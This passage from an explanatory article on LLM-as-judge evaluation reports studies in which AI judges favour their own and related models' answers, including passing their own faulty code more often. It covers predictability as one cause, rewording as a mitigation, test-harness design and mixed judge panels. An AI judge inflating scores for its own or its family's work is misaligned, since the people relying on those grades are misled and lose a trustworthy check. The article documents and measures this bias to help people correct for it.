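| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 6.52 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 4.62 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 4.39 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 6.99 | 18.8% |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, but comparing the judges by these figures is unfair. The other judges already placed Opus's answers at about 2.0 on average, so Opus could raise them by at most about one place, and it raised them by 0.97.

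For family preference, Ansari and colleagues report that judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each judge's own answer, so it doesn't separate self-preference from family preference. But the two averages together are enough for a rough estimate. Let s be the places a judge adds to its own answer and c the places it adds to its relative's, both compared with judges from other families. One of the seven other judges in the first average is the relative, so:

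s − c/7 = 1.22

(s + c)/2 = 1.27

Solving these gives an s of about 1.4 and a c of about 1.2. On average, these judges favoured the other model in their family almost as much as themselves. Excluding only the model under test from the panel would therefore leave most of the problem.

Removing the grading criteria barely changed the self-preference, which was 1.26 places on 100 questions. It also appeared in simulated patient consultations, at 0.5 to 0.6 places. The study shows that each judge disagrees with the others about its own answers, but not which of them is right, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers.

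### Familiar text as an explanation

A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, so researchers can measure how predictable a response is to a given judge. Models in the same family had similar training and tend to produce text that is predictable to one another. If a judge scores text higher for being predictable, it will favour its own family even when it isn't told which model wrote each response.

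Awuni and colleagues found that the typical token had a probability of about 50% when the judge and author shared a family and 25% when they did not. Controlling for this difference in their regression lowered the same-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. The increase in odds from sharing a family with the judge fell from 35% to 12%.

That doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of the bias. In this kind of regression, adding another variable can by itself change a coefficient. Something else, such as a shared idea of what a good answer contains, could also make a response both more predictable and more appealing to a related judge. Awuni and colleagues suggest a better test, which would vary the predictability of responses while holding their quality fixed.

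Other results suggest that predictability explains only part of the bias. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge. On LiveCodeBench, the open models were about 1.5 times as likely to pass their own faulty programs, even among the most predictable quarter of outputs. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges scored selections that they or other models had made, a design that removed differences in writing style. After adjusting for quality and strictness, the researchers found no significant self-preference. They count this as evidence against familiarity, but the same result would be expected if the wording is what makes an output familiar.

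The same paper found that judges gave their own work an average of 5.16 when the label correctly named them as the author and 4.60 when it named another model. Ansari and colleagues found instead that showing the authors' names reduced self-preference slightly, by 0.09 places. Their labels were model names, and a model may not recognise its own name, so "this is yours" could have a stronger effect than "gpt-5.6-sol". Hiding the names is not enough to remove self-preference, because Ansari and colleagues' main results come from judges that never saw them.

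### Whether rewording removes the preference

If judges favour a familiar style, rewording the responses should reduce self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) had DeepSeek V3 rewrite two models' responses in the same style. With an "attractive" style, self-preference fell to 1.4% for one model and 7.2% for the other. With a humorous style, it fell to 1.2% and 5.9%. The remaining preference may come from the content.

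*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that replacing some words with synonyms also reduced self-preference. In a stronger version of the test, the judge itself reworded its competitor's answer so that both answers would have the judge's style. The judge became better at recognising its own answer and favoured it more often when it was wrong, even though matching the styles should have removed the remaining clues.

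Their explanation is that a judge can prefer an answer because it sounds familiar or because the judge agrees with it. Once the difference in style was gone, the judge relied more on agreement. Rewording can't remove a preference based on agreement without changing what the answer says.

To test for family preference by paraphrasing, a tester would also need to reword other families' responses in the same way and compare the drops in score. Otherwise a drop could mean that the rewording made the responses worse.

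### What a harness would need

A test for family preference needs responses from several families and judges from those same families, and every judge has to grade every family's responses without seeing the models' names. At least some families need two models so that self-preference can be separated from family preference. Pairwise judges should see each pair in both orders.

A second judge cannot replace human scores. Suppose a judge from family B joins the judge in the earlier example, which added a point to its own family's answers:

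| | Family A's responses | Family B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Judge from family B | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Human scores | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Judge A scores its own family 0.6 points higher than family B, and judge B scores its own family 0.7 points higher than family A. Their combined favouritism is 1.3 points, but it cannot be divided between them without human scores. Human raters score family B 0.4 points higher, so judge A's bias is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 and judge B's is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. For code, test results can replace the human scores.

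Some judges are stricter than others, so the calculation compares the gap between the scores each judge gives to the families, rather than the raw scores. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of competing answers, so it was probably strict with every model.

A test of four families requires 16 calls per prompt if the judges score one response at a time, and 48 if they compare pairs in both orders. Awuni and colleagues used 194 prompts, which gave a margin of error of about 2.7 points for each family. With ten prompts, as in some of RAND's tests, their margin would have been about 12 points, far larger than any preference they found.

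### When mixed panels help

A panel with judges from several families can cancel favouritism, provided that each candidate's family has a judge on it. When candidates from families A and B meet before a panel of k judges, with one judge from each of their families, the average verdict is off by:

remaining bias = (judge A's bias − judge B's bias) / k

If judge A adds 6 points to its own family's scores and judge B adds 3 to its own family's, averaging across a four-member panel that includes both gives family A an advantage of only 0.75 points over family B. With a three-member panel that includes judge A but no judge from family B, the advantage is 2 points. Excluding related judges, as Konkord does, becomes difficult when a leaderboard covers every major developer.

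In Stahl and colleagues' study, a majority vote of the three judges also matched human ratings better than any single judge did.

Pombal and colleagues tested a committee of five judges, one from each family. On LiveCodeBench, majority voting lowered the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.2 to 4.2, and for Claude Sonnet's from 1.8 to 1.3. Four of the five judges had no relation to GPT-5, so the remaining 4.2 is probably due more to the subtlety of GPT-5's mistakes than to favouritism. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically clear.

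The paper attributes the improvement mainly to including accurate judges, and to a lesser extent to mixing families. The regression behind this claim does not support the claim, because it predicts the members' average individual bias, not the bias of their combined vote. In the regression, committees with more accurate members also had a higher average bias.

Shared mistakes limit how much voting helps, as they do with averaging. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model's response had failed, so any "pass" was a mistake. The five judges passed the same failed responses more often than chance would predict, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench.

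Suppose five judges each make a mistake on 20% of items. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 5.8% of items. If all five give the same verdict on 30% of items and judge the rest independently, the majority is wrong on 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5.8% = 10%. This is still lower than one judge's error rate, but adding more judges with the same shared mistakes cannot bring it below 6%.

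Judges from different companies can share mistakes too, because developers often train models on similar data. Pombal and colleagues say it is an open question how best to measure this relatedness. A tester can measure the overlap in mistakes directly by giving every judge on the panel the same responses with known faults and counting how often they miss the same faults.
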